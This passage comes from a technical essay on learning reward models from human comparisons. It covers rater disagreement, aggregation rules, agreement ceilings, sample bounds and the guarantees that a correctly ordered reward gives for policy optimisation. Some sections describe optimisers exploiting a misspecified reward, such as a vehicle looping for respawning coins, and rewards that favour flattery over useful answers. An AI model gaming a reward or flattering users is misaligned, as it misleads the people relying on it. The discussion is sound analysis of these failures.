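They suggest at least making the disagreement visible, by estimating a range of possible rewards for each response. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, a standard reward model scored the harmful response higher than the safe one 25% of the time. A model that estimated a range and scored each response near the bottom of it made this mistake 13% of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The population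 aligned set is still empty on such data, but the model now distinguishes a disputed response from one that everybody finds moderately good.

### Separate rewards, or no reward

Another option is to learn a reward for each person or group. This replaces the single empty set with an aligned set for each person, which is non-empty if that person's preferences meet the conditions for one individual. The rewards that agree with everybody are those in every one of these sets, and there are none if people disagree on enough pairs. Learning separate rewards suits a system that knows who is using it, but requires labels that identify the rater or the group. Shirali and colleagues also warn that training and storing separate reward models is expensive.

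A system that must behave the same way towards everyone still has to combine the rewards. One proposal is a max-min rule, which makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. Suppose response X is worth 3 to the first group and 1 to the second, and response Y is worth 1.5 and 2. The lowest values are 1 for X and 1.5 for Y, so the rule chooses Y. But adding 10 to both of the second group's values fits that group's answers equally well, and the lowest values then become 3 for X and 1.5 for Y, so the rule chooses X.

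The average does not have this problem, since adding a constant to one group's rewards raises the average for every response equally. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, only weighted averages, possibly with a constant added, give an order that does not depend on such arbitrary choices. Averaging requires knowing the scale of each group's rewards, which their model infers from how often people of each type choose one response over another. Knowing every group's aligned set exactly would not provide this scale or settle how to combine the rewards, because multiplying one group's reward by 10 leaves it in that group's set but gives the group ten times as much weight in the average.

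Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward with a model that predicts how often people prefer one response to another. It then looks for a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. The model scores pairs directly, so it can match every majority, even in a cycle, without requiring an aligned reward to exist. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that the resulting policy is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that can choose at random. In the three-group cycle, it gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. Training on a reward would instead tend to favour whichever response happened to score slightly higher.

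Liu, Long and colleagues argue that this approach preserves minority preferences. They prove that, without tied votes, the policy mixes several responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. If there is one, the policy always chooses it, however narrow its majorities. In one of their examples, a response that beats its three rivals with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote receives all the probability. The chatbot for students would likewise never mention Pell Grants if the majority preferred answers that left them out.

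## Can data show whether a zero-risk reward exists?

Comparisons can show that no reward agrees with a whole population, but not that one does. If the population aligned set contains a reward, that reward almost surely fits any random sample, so a sample that no reward fits rules out every candidate. If some reward does fit the sample, the next comparison may still contradict that reward.

The simplest contradiction is a pair that received both labels. One such pair is enough to show that no zero-risk reward exists, provided that researchers drew it at random from the population. A contradiction on a specially constructed pair, which the normal sampling would never produce, doesn't show this.

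This applies to the labels as people gave them. If the clean label is instead the majority's answer, opposite answers to the same question are not a contradiction, and any contradiction must be among the majority answers. Identifying those takes many labels per pair. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, ten random answers favour the true majority with probability 0.63, tie with probability 0.20 and favour the minority with probability 0.17. A cycle among sampled majorities may therefore be due to sampling error.

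### Two tests for a contradiction

If each response can have any score, we can test whether some reward fits all the labels by searching for cycles. We draw an arrow from the preferred response to the rejected one in every comparison, then repeatedly remove any response that no arrow points to, along with its arrows. If this removes every response, the order of removal is a ranking that fits all the labels. If it stops early, every remaining response has lost to another remaining one, so there is a cycle and no reward fits all the labels. Opposite labels on one pair form a cycle of length two. The running time grows linearly with the number of responses and comparisons.

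For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the test is the linear program mentioned earlier. Let z be the preferred trajectory's features minus the rejected one's, added up over the steps with any discounting. The program looks for weights w, each between −1 and 1, that make the smallest margin t as large as possible:

maximise t, subject to w · z ≥ t for every comparison.

Some choice of weights fits the sample if and only if the largest t is positive. If every distinct step has its own feature, this condition tests whether any Markov reward fits the sample.

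A sample can pass the first test and fail the second. The earlier preferences about the screwdriver and the wrench contained no cycle, but no step reward with a fixed discount factor matched both.

For some rewards, Muslimani and colleagues could check their assumption that an aligned reward exists for the sample. In their user study, reinforcement learning practitioners tuned eight weights by hand for Lunar Lander. The researchers could test almost instantly whether any choice of those weights fits all 148 comparisons by solving a linear program with the eight weights as variables and one constraint per comparison.

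Many datasets cannot fail either test because their comparisons don't overlap. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces a dataset called Community Alignment, lists one annotator per prompt for both Anthropic HH and PRISM, so two people never label the same pair. Community Alignment has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts, but each annotator only picks the best of four responses. That gives three comparisons, all won by the same response, which cannot form a cycle, so contradictions can arise only between different people's choices.

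### Why a good fit is weak evidence

If every response appears in only one comparison, we can find scores that fit any set of labels, even labels chosen by coin toss. A large enough network can memorise those scores and bring the training loss close to zero, but it would still be wrong half the time on new coin tosses. Near-zero training loss is therefore evidence of the network's capacity and almost no evidence about the population.

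*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) gives a less extreme example. The researchers trained reward models on people's ratings of scientific hypotheses. When they included every pair, even those whose order followed from other pairs, training accuracy was near 90% but test accuracy stayed below 60%. They then kept only neighbouring pairs in each ranking. That may help training, but a chain of neighbouring pairs can never contain a cycle, so it can't be used to test for one.

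Fresh comparisons are better evidence. If a reward was fixed beforehand and orders n new random comparisons correctly, its 0-1 risk is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because a reward with a higher risk would order them all correctly with probability below (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5%. For a thousand comparisons this bound is 0.3%, and it stays above zero for any finite number.

### What repeated labels reveal

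When people disagree, repeated labels put a limit on how well any reward can do. Let q again be the probability of the less common answer on a pair. Two random people disagree if one gives the minority answer and the other the majority answer, which has probability 2q(1 − q). Averaging over pairs gives

R = E[q] and d = E[2q(1 − q)],

where R is the lowest 0-1 risk of any prediction and d is the fraction of pairs on which two labellers disagree.

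Since q is at most one half, 2(1 − q) is at least 1, so q is at most 2q(1 − q). Averaging gives R ≤ d. For the other bound, the curve 2q(1 − q) bends downwards, so the average of its values is at most its value at the average q. This means that d ≤ 2R(1 − R), and solving for R gives

(1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2 ≤ R ≤ d.

If two people agree on 73% of pairs, the disagreement rate d is 0.27 and √(1 − 2d) is about 0.68, so R is between 16% and 27%. So no reward, however large its network, can match more than about 84% of individual labels.

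R can equal either bound. It is 16% if every pair splits 84 to 16, and 27% if people are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%. The lower bound applies to every reward, but a reward's risk can exceed the upper bound if the reward cannot agree with every majority. For example, if three unanimous preferences form a cycle, d is zero but the best reward has a risk of 1/3.

A third label per pair does not narrow the range, because three people are unanimous with probability 1 − 3q(1 − q), which again depends only on q(1 − q). A fourth label does help, because with 73% agreement, four people would split two against two on 11% of pairs in the first case and 20% in the second.

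An estimate of the limit from a few labels can be too high if the same labels are used to score it. With three coin tosses per pair, the majority of the three matches 75% of the tosses on average, although nobody can predict a new toss more than half the time. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this for emotion labels by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the limit and one for scoring. If a classifier still appears to exceed the limit, the paper treats this as a sign of a faulty estimate or leaked test labels. The calculation with d avoids the same problem by comparing different people's answers, but it assumes that they answered independently.

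### How often do people agree?

Recent figures for human agreement vary. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, cite agreement of about 63% on Anthropic HH. They also analysed MultiPref, which has several judgements per pair, and found that people took opposite sides on overall quality for 46% of pairs, while 87% of examples had fully consistent labels for harmlessness. *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, reports that people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs.

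Agreement depends heavily on which pairs people see, as the results in *IsoVRBench* (2026), which tests reward models for video, illustrate. When people compared videos from three trained generators, their mean pairwise agreement was only 59.4%. On a separate set of pairs, built by changing how a video was made, people's choices matched the intended answer 84% to 100% of the time.

Filtering can also make agreement look higher than it was. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the three most similar judgements on each pair and dropped pairs on which even those differed widely. They then measured a weighted kappa of 0.890, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) gives 0.389 for the earlier HelpSteer2 data and 0.268 for a dataset with four annotations per pair. The comparison is rough, because the HelpSteer2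 preferences came from separate ratings of each response. Still, a reward that fits the filtered labels may not fit the pairs that were dropped.

#### Do people agree with themselves?

Disagreement between people may reflect different tastes, or slips and changes of mind. Asking the same person again helps to separate these causes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot responses written with and without personal information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same response in 51 cases, or 68%. This rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

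The formula above also applies to one person if q is the probability of that person's less common answer. Agreement of 68% then puts the lowest possible risk between 20% and 32%, so even a reward made for one individual could not match every label. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change.

| Who judged, and what | Agreement | Range for the lowest 0-1 risk |
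|---|---|---|
| Videos from three generators (*IsoVRBench*) | 59.4% | 28–41% |
| Chatbot responses in HH (cited by Wang and colleagues) | about 63% | 25–37% |
| The same person after three days (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 68.0% | 20–32% |
| Sampled response pairs (*TaP*) | nearly 80% | 11–20% |

If different people judged the same pairs and each person judged them twice, we could split disagreement exactly into lasting differences between people and individual inconsistency. If person i picks the first option with probability pᵢ, two answers from that person differ with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Subtracting the average of this over people from the probability that two random people disagree leaves twice the variance of pᵢ. If random people disagree on 37% of pairs and individuals contradict themselves on 20%, then 17 percentage points come from lasting differences between people. The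 other 20 would remain even if everyone had the same tastes. This works only if people answer afresh the second time, because remembering their first answer would hide their inconsistency.

In the video data, the three choices for a prompt within a single pass formed a cycle in only 5 of 240 cases (2.1%), compared with 25% for random choices. Suppose that everyone shared one ranking of the three videos and that each choice independently had probability s of being wrong. A cycle appears if only the choice between the best and worst video is wrong, or if only that choice is right, so its probability is s(1 − s)² + s²(1 − s) = s(1 − s). A cycle rate of 2.1% then implies that s is about 2.1%, so two passes should agree on 96% of choices, but they agreed on only 59%. As *IsoVRBench* concludes, the low agreement comes from rankings that differ between passes, although the choices within each pass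 are nearly free of cycles.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined people's ratings on a 100-point scale. In the PRISM dataset, the same annotator's scores for near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A changed score does not always reverse a comparison, since the other response may score much higher or lower.

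In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so these inconsistencies are not symmetric noise. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. If the clean label means the majority's answer, it can therefore depend on which annotators researchers keep.

### How close are reward models to the limit?

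PPE Preference, a common benchmark for predicting human preferences, uses votes on chatbot responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 79.8% accuracy for its best model, compared with 59% to 64% for earlier open reward models and 67.7% for GPT-4o as a judge. If two voters agreed on 73% of these pairs, the best possible accuracy would be at most 84%, and this model would be close to it. Without repeated votes on the same pairs, we can't tell how many of the remaining errors a better reward would avoid.

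A reward model's accuracy on one population may not carry over to another. *Open Rubric System* (2026) tested a Skywork-Reward-V2 model on responses to real user queries and measured 76.3% accuracy on writing tasks but 64.0% on questions. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary reward model predicted between 71.5% and 87.5% of decisive human votes, depending on the subject, and a public one predicted between 57.3% and 70.8%. Both models in *DualEval* were most accurate on mathematics, where people can often check which answer is right.

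A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If people split 84 to 16 on every pair, two people agree 73% of the time, but a model that always picks the majority's choice agrees with either of them 84% of the time. In *TaP*, agreement between people and language models reached 90%, while agreement between people was nearly 80%. Higher agreement does not show that a model knows someone's preferences better than they do.

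For the same reason, the best possible accuracy can be higher than the rate at which labellers agree. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had an accuracy of 72.8% on strong preferences, and people repeated such preferences 73.9% of the time. But a repeat rate of 73.9% allows a best possible accuracy anywhere from 74% to 85%, so the model may have been close to the best possible accuracy or about 12 percentage points below it.

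### How many comparisons identify an aligned reward?

Suppose that an aligned reward does exist and that training chooses from a finite number H of candidates. A candidate with a risk above ε fits n random comparisons with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than exp(−εn). The probability that any such candidate fits them all is then at most H × exp(−εn). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

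n ≥ (log H + log(1/δ)) / ε.

With a million candidates, a 5% error and 99% confidence, this is (13.8 + 4.6) / 0.05, or about 370 comparisons. With a billion candidates it is about 510. The number of candidates matters little because the formula uses only its logarithm, but halving the permitted error doubles the number of comparisons.

The argument doesn't assume that an aligned reward exists, so if a candidate fits all 370 comparisons, we can be 99% confident that its risk is at most 5% either way. A perfect fit is therefore good evidence of low risk when the class is small relative to the amount of data. But a network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, and the formula then requires about 220 billion comparisons.

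The assumption guarantees that some candidate will fit. Without the assumption, training has to pick the candidate with the fewest errors, and the number of errors varies from sample to sample. The standard bound for getting within five percentage points of the best of a million candidates, with the same confidence, is then about 15,300 comparisons instead of 370.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also assume that the class contains the true reward. They assume that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and their bound on the error in the learned parameters shrinks roughly as 1/√n when the data are informative enough. An earlier bound for nonlinear rewards included an error that more data could not remove. But under the Bradley-Terry model, even perfectly accurate parameters do not give zero risk.

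### Choosing the questions

Random comparisons become wasteful once most candidate rewards predict the same answers, so Xie and colleagues choose pairs on which the remaining candidates differ. Their method, hypothesis space batch cutting, samples 16 reward networks that fit the answers so far and generates pairs of clips that at least five of the 16 rank differently from the rest. A person labels ten such pairs, the program discards every reward that contradicts a label, and the cycle repeats.

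If all labels are true and the class contains the person's reward, the number of questions needed for an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ is at most of the order of

ζ × (D log ζ + log(log(1/ε)/δ)) × log(1/ε).

D is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different sets of labels the class can fit. The disagreement coefficient ζ (zeta) measures how slowly the region of disputed pairs shrinks as the candidates improve. The gain comes from the last factor, log(1/ε), which grows only from 3.0 to 5.3 when the error is reduced from 5% to 0.5%, whereas the same reduction takes ten times as many random comparisons. The gain can disappear if ζ is large. The formula also leaves out a constant, so it doesn't give an actual number of questions.

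#### One false label

Discarding every reward that contradicts a label is risky. Xie and colleagues prove that a single false label permanently removes the person's true reward, because later steps never restore a discarded candidate. The exception is a false label on a pair that the true reward scores equally. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a batch of ten has no errors with probability 0.35, and five batches in a row have none with probability 0.005.

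A conservative cut allows for some false labels. For a chosen number γ, it keeps every reward that agrees with at least a fraction 1 − γ of the labels in each batch, rounded down to a whole label. In a batch of ten labels with γ = 0.2, a reward may contradict two. The true reward always survives if no batch contains more false labels than a reward may contradict.

That condition is stricter than a limit on the average error rate. If each label is wrong independently with probability 0.2, a batch of ten contains more than two false labels 32% of the time, and the true reward survives ten batches with probability 0.02. Raising γ to 0.3 increases that probability only to 0.28. A more cautious cut also keeps more wrong rewards. Once the method tolerates contradictions, finding a surviving reward no longer shows that any reward agrees with every comparison in the sample.

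The experiments simulated people with a program that used a known reward to label pairs, then flipped some of the labels in each batch. They set γ to the actual share of flipped labels. The table gives average performance over five runs, measured with the known reward. The baseline learns rewards as in PEBBLE, an established method.

| Task | Using the known reward | No false labels: baseline / batch cutting | 30% false labels: baseline / batch cutting |
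|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 148.6 | 143.3 / 137.8 | 42.8 / 111.3 |
| Make a two-legged robot walk | 472.9 | 444.4 / 459.4 | 277.0 / 417.2 |
| Make a humanoid stand up | 210.1 | 107.0 / 134.7 | 69.3 / 106.5 |

With false labels, batch cutting lost much less performance than the baseline. In a separate test on the walking task with 20% false labels, setting γ to zero hurt performance badly, while setting it to 30% made little difference. Overestimating the error rate somewhat therefore seems safer than ignoring it. The researchers knew that rate because they had created the errors, but with real people they would have to estimate it, for instance from repeated labels.

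## What does zero risk guarantee about behaviour?

A reward with zero risk orders pairs as people do, but training aims to produce a policy, which for a language model assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. If the reward orders all responses correctly, optimising it improves on the starting policy. This guarantee does not cover choices between uncertain outcomes or behaviour that people never compared.

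### The right order improves the policy

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* proves the positive result for the usual last stage of RLHF, which looks for the policy π that maximises

average reward under π − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, and the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. The solution multiplies the reference probability of each response a by

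w(a) = exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where r(a) is the learned reward and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Theorem 1 applies when there are finitely many responses, the reference policy gives each one positive probability, and at least two differ in true reward. The new policy then has a strictly higher average true reward than the reference if the learned reward is higher whenever the true reward is higher. A learned reward with zero 0-1 risk meets this last condition if the labels follow the true reward and every pair of responses has positive probability in the population.

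The proof can be short. The average of w under the reference policy is 1, so the gain in average true reward R equals the covariance of R and w. For two independent draws a and b from the reference policy, this is

gain = ½ × E[(R(a) − R(b)) × (w(a) − w(b))].

A truly better response also has a larger w, so the product is never negative, and for at least one pair it is positive.

The paper uses the covariance argument for methods such as DPO and gives a longer proof for RLHF. One step of the longer proof assumes that, of any two responses with different true rewards, one becomes more probable and the other less. This can fail with three responses, because the best two may both become more probable. The covariance argument also covers RLHF, without this assumption. It doesn't depend on the paper's false theorem about calibrated losses either, because it starts from a reward that already ranks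 the responses correctly.

For example, suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Its average true reward is 0.63. A learned reward of 1, 0.1 and 0 ranks the responses correctly but scores B far too low. With β = 1, optimising this learned reward gives A, B and C probabilities of 56%, 23% and 21%, which raises the average true reward to 0.77. Optimising the true reward itself would raise it to 0.80.

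Weakening the penalty by lowering β raises the average true reward further, because we can treat the policy for β = 1 as a new reference and apply the theorem again. The average approaches 1 as β falls. If the learned reward gets the order right everywhere, optimising it harder therefore never lowers the average true reward.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a similar result for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the one with the highest reward is selected. If the reward ranks all responses correctly, the selected response is always the truly best of the N, so no other reward does better.

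### Training may take very long to get there

Theorem 1 describes the optimum, but training approaches it in small steps. Razin and colleagues show that the speed depends on the reward variance, which measures how much the reward differs between the model's likely responses. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold lower variance raises this minimum tenfold. A reward can order all responses correctly and still give almost the same score to every likely one. For policies with a separate parameter for each response, they prove that training with such a reward can be arbitrarily slow, and that training can be fast with a reward that misorders nearly all pairs if it gives one good response a high score.

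They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using a high-quality reward model in place of human preferences as the true reward. They compared five learned rewards with a flattened copy of the true reward, which ranked responses the same way but had a variance of only 0.11. The learned rewards had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of the model's own responses correctly. Training on the flattened copy nevertheless raised the true reward significantly more slowly. Low accuracy did matter later, because with enough training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

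Some errors even speed up training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that training can stall for an arbitrarily long time around a mediocre response that the model already gives often. A reward that wrongly scores this response low avoids the delay. They also developed accuracy measures that weight each ordering error by how much it harms training. These typically predicted the trained model's quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

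### Order is not size

Suppose A is a parcel that arrives today, B is one that arrives tomorrow and C is one that is lost, with true values of 1, 0.9 and 0. A learned reward of 1, 0.1 and 0 orders all three pairs correctly, so its 0-1 risk is zero. A system using this reward has to choose between a courier that always delivers tomorrow and one that delivers today half of the time and loses the parcel otherwise. The expected learned reward is 0.1 for the first courier and 0.5 for the second, so the system chooses the second. Their expected true values are 0.9 and 0.5, so this choice reduces the true value by 0.4 per parcel on average.

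The loss can be much larger. If B is truly worth 0.999 but has a learned reward of 0.001, the system chooses a 1% chance of A over a certain B, and loses 0.989. Theorem 1 does not rule this out because it assumes training can set the probability of each outcome freely, whereas here the system can only choose a courier.

A language model chooses its responses directly, but a similar problem arises when one change to the model affects many prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt with a model that improves the style on two others. The correction is worth 100 and each style improvement 0.2, but the second model wins two comparisons and the first wins only one. They prove that no algorithm can always find the most preferred model from such comparisons alone. They also observed trade-offs between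 examples in one DPO run, where 27 of the 100 validation examples they tracked had a higher loss than at the start, although the overall loss fell.

Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better response. Five people gave more than 25,000 such judgements, which took roughly 6% to 10% longer than plain comparisons. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on comparisons. Some advantage is unsurprising, because only the first model was trained on amounts.

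#### Comparing gambles fixes the scale

Comparisons can also reveal the relative sizes of differences in value if people compare gambles. Suppose someone chooses between a certain delivery tomorrow and a courier who delivers today with probability p and otherwise loses the parcel. Someone with the true values above prefers the gamble exactly when p is greater than 0.9. A reward that agrees with this person for almost every p must place B nine tenths of the way from C to A. Only the zero point and the unit of measurement remain free. If each question halves the range of possible values, ten questions locate B to within 0.001.

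This assumes that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people tend to give rare bad events too much weight. Under its weighting formula, with a commonly cited parameter of 0.61, someone who values B at 0.9 would accept the gamble only when p exceeds about 0.975. A program that assumes people compare expected values would therefore put B at about 0.975. The study did not involve real people. In its simulations of a robot moving among pedestrians, when the simulated users had risk attitudes, rewards learned under the expected-value assumption led to worse choices than rewards learned with a model of those attitudes.

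#### What comparisons leave undetermined

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much of a reward remains unknown even with unlimited data. In the table, "shaping" means potential-based shaping whose potential Φ has the same value in every starting state.

| What people compare | How they choose | What remains unknown |
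|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length | always the higher return | the scale, rewards for impossible transitions and, in some environments, the relative sizes of step rewards |
| Clips of any length | Bradley-Terry model | only rewards for impossible transitions |
| Whole trajectories | always the higher return | at least the scale, shaping and rewards for unreachable transitions |
| Whole trajectories | Bradley-Terry model | shaping and rewards for unreachable transitions |
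| Gambles over whole trajectories | always the higher expected return | the scale, shaping and rewards for unreachable transitions |

Random answers are more informative than perfectly reliable ones because they favour the higher-return option more often as the return difference grows, so its size can be inferred from how often each answer occurs. Zero 0-1 risk is possible only when the answers are not random, and ordinary comparisons then contain no information about size. The advantage of random answers depends on the Bradley-Terry model being exactly right, as Skalse and colleagues stress.

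Much of the remaining ambiguity is harmless if the aim is an optimal policy in the same environment. Shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that even a reward learned from people who judge by regret can keep the optimal policies. However, the ambiguity can change which policies are optimal when comparisons are perfectly reliable and the environment has random outcomes, as in the courier example. Rewards for transitions that are impossible in the original environment can also matter when the environment changes. If a robot's floor is always dry during training, the comparisons don't constrain its reward for driving across a wet one.

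### Behaviour that no comparison covered

The population aligned set depends on which pairs the sampling produces, but an optimiser also searches behaviour outside those pairs. In the earlier grid example, every route ended at the goal, and a reward of 1.5 per coin and −1 per move agreed with all the comparisons. Suppose two neighbouring squares each hold a coin that reappears whenever the vehicle leaves. Driving back and forth between them then earns 0.5 per move, or 50 in a hundred moves, while driving straight to the goal earns only 8 if the goal is still worth 10. The optimiser therefore keeps the vehicle driving back and forth. The reward's 0-1 risk is still zero if the population contains only short routes to the goal.

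Adding a few comparisons with circling routes makes the risk positive, but the risk may still be tiny. Suppose the two trajectories in each pair are drawn independently from a finite list, and redrawn if they are identical. If no trajectory has a probability above one half and a disastrous one has probability p, a reward that ranks the disaster first and orders everything else correctly has a 0-1 risk of at most 4p. An optimiser without a penalty chooses the disaster however small p is. So for any positive level of risk, some population allows the worst possible behaviour.

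For a given population, a small enough risk guarantees that the reward makes no errors. If every trajectory has probability at least q, each pair comes up with probability at least 2q², so a risk below 2q² is enough. With a thousand equally likely trajectories, that threshold is two in a million. For long texts, it is far too small to check.

A reward's accuracy can depend on where the pairs come from. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, a reward trained only on existing responses correctly ordered 76% of pairs of such responses, but only 59% of pairs written by the model about to be trained with that reward. Liu and colleagues warn that accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee good results, because optimisation can concentrate on the responses where the reward is most wrong.

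#### How far the penalty helps

The KL penalty discourages responses that the reference policy rarely gives, but how strongly it does so depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose a bad response has a reference probability of one in a million and β is 0.1. If all other responses have the same learned reward and the bad one's is 1 higher, its probability becomes about 2%. If the gap is 2, its probability becomes 99.8%. Zero 0-1 risk places no limit on this gap, because doubling an aligned reward gives another aligned reward.

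*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies the penalty by treating the learned reward as the true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common, some policies score extremely well despite the penalty but are hardly better than the reference in true value. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, optimisation under the penalty raises the true value. A low average error is compatible with both cases.

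Stopping training early is another protection. Shang and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only on responses that are initially improbable, training on either one leads to nearly the same policy for a limited time. The result covers a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients. It is little help for long training, because the initial probability allowed for those responses shrinks very quickly as training continues. If the rewards differ by at most 1 and the feature vectors have length at most 1, keeping the two policies within 0.01 of each other requires an initial probability below about one in a million for one unit of training time, and below about one in 24 billion for two.

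### When people prefer what is worse for them

A reward with zero risk has the right order for Theorem 1 only if people prefer the responses with higher true rewards. They may not if "true reward" means how much a response benefits them. Whitfill and Slocum cite studies in which preference-based measures gave higher scores to length, polished style and flattery, sometimes when factual errors were left uncorrected. If people reliably prefer a flattering answer to a useful one, a reward with zero risk must score the flattering answer higher. If people always prefer the less beneficial response, the covariance in the proof is negative, and optimising the reward is guaranteed to make the policy worse for them.

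### When the risk is small but not zero

Best-of-N sampling keeps a useful guarantee if the reward's risk is small on pairs of the model's own responses. Four candidates form six pairs, so a reward with a risk of 1% orders all six correctly, and so picks the best candidate, at least 94% of the time. Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs, so the risk must be about 0.05% for the same bound to guarantee 94%.

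The policy-improvement guarantee also weakens gradually as the learned reward makes more errors, provided the pairs are independent draws from the reference policy. Suppose the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learned reward misorders or ties a share ε of the pairs, and the new policy multiplies no response's probability by more than W. In the covariance formula, these errors then reduce the gain from the other pairs by at most εW/2. With ε = 0.01 and W = 10, the reduction is at most 0.05. But if the learned rewards span a range of 2 and β is 0.1, W could be as large as exp(20), or about 485 million, and the bound is useless.

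Stronger guarantees need small errors in the sizes of the reward differences. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that either the share of misordered pairs or the average squared error can be small while the other is large. Multiplying a reward by a large number adds no ordering errors but makes the squared error huge. If most responses are almost equally good, tiny errors in their scores can scramble the order. The paper also proves that no formula based only on the pairwise error and a divergence between policies can bound the loss in expected reward for every problem.

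Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, measure squared error after subtracting each prompt's average reward, because an error shared by all responses to a prompt does not affect the choice between them. Let δ be the square root of the average squared error under the reference policy. If a policy gives no response more than C times its reference probability, its average error is at most √C × δ. Choosing the best such policy according to the learned reward therefore loses at most 2√C × δ compared with choosing the best one according to the true reward. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 for C = 100 and 2 for C = 10,000. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, a bound of 2 exceeds their whole range.

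A small excess logistic risk can provide such a δ if answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and return differences are bounded. The size of δ depends on the curvature of the loss, which is 0.25 at a return difference of 0 but only 0.0066 at 5. If all differences are at most 5, an excess risk of 0.001 still allows a typical error of 0.55 in the differences. Agarwal and colleagues' bound for methods such as DPO depends on curvature and on coverage, which is how often the data contain a policy's responses. In their summarisation experiment, IPO's squared loss did better than DPO's logistic loss, and they attribute this to the squared loss's more favourable curvature.

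Ordinary optimisation needs good coverage of every policy it might choose. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains how pessimistic methods relax this requirement. They choose the option with the highest lower confidence bound on its reward, rather than the highest estimated reward. An option with little data has a wide confidence interval and so a low bound, which makes it unlikely to be chosen just because its reward was overestimated. The data then need to cover only one good policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proves a guarantee of this kind when the class contains the true reward.

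With a KL penalty, a pessimistic method can benefit more from a smaller error. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), the loss compared with the best penalised policy is at most the smaller of

√(C₁ × e) and C₂ × e / β,

where e is the average squared error on the data and C₁ and C₂ measure how well the data cover that best policy. Reducing e a hundredfold reduces the first bound tenfold and the second a hundredfold.
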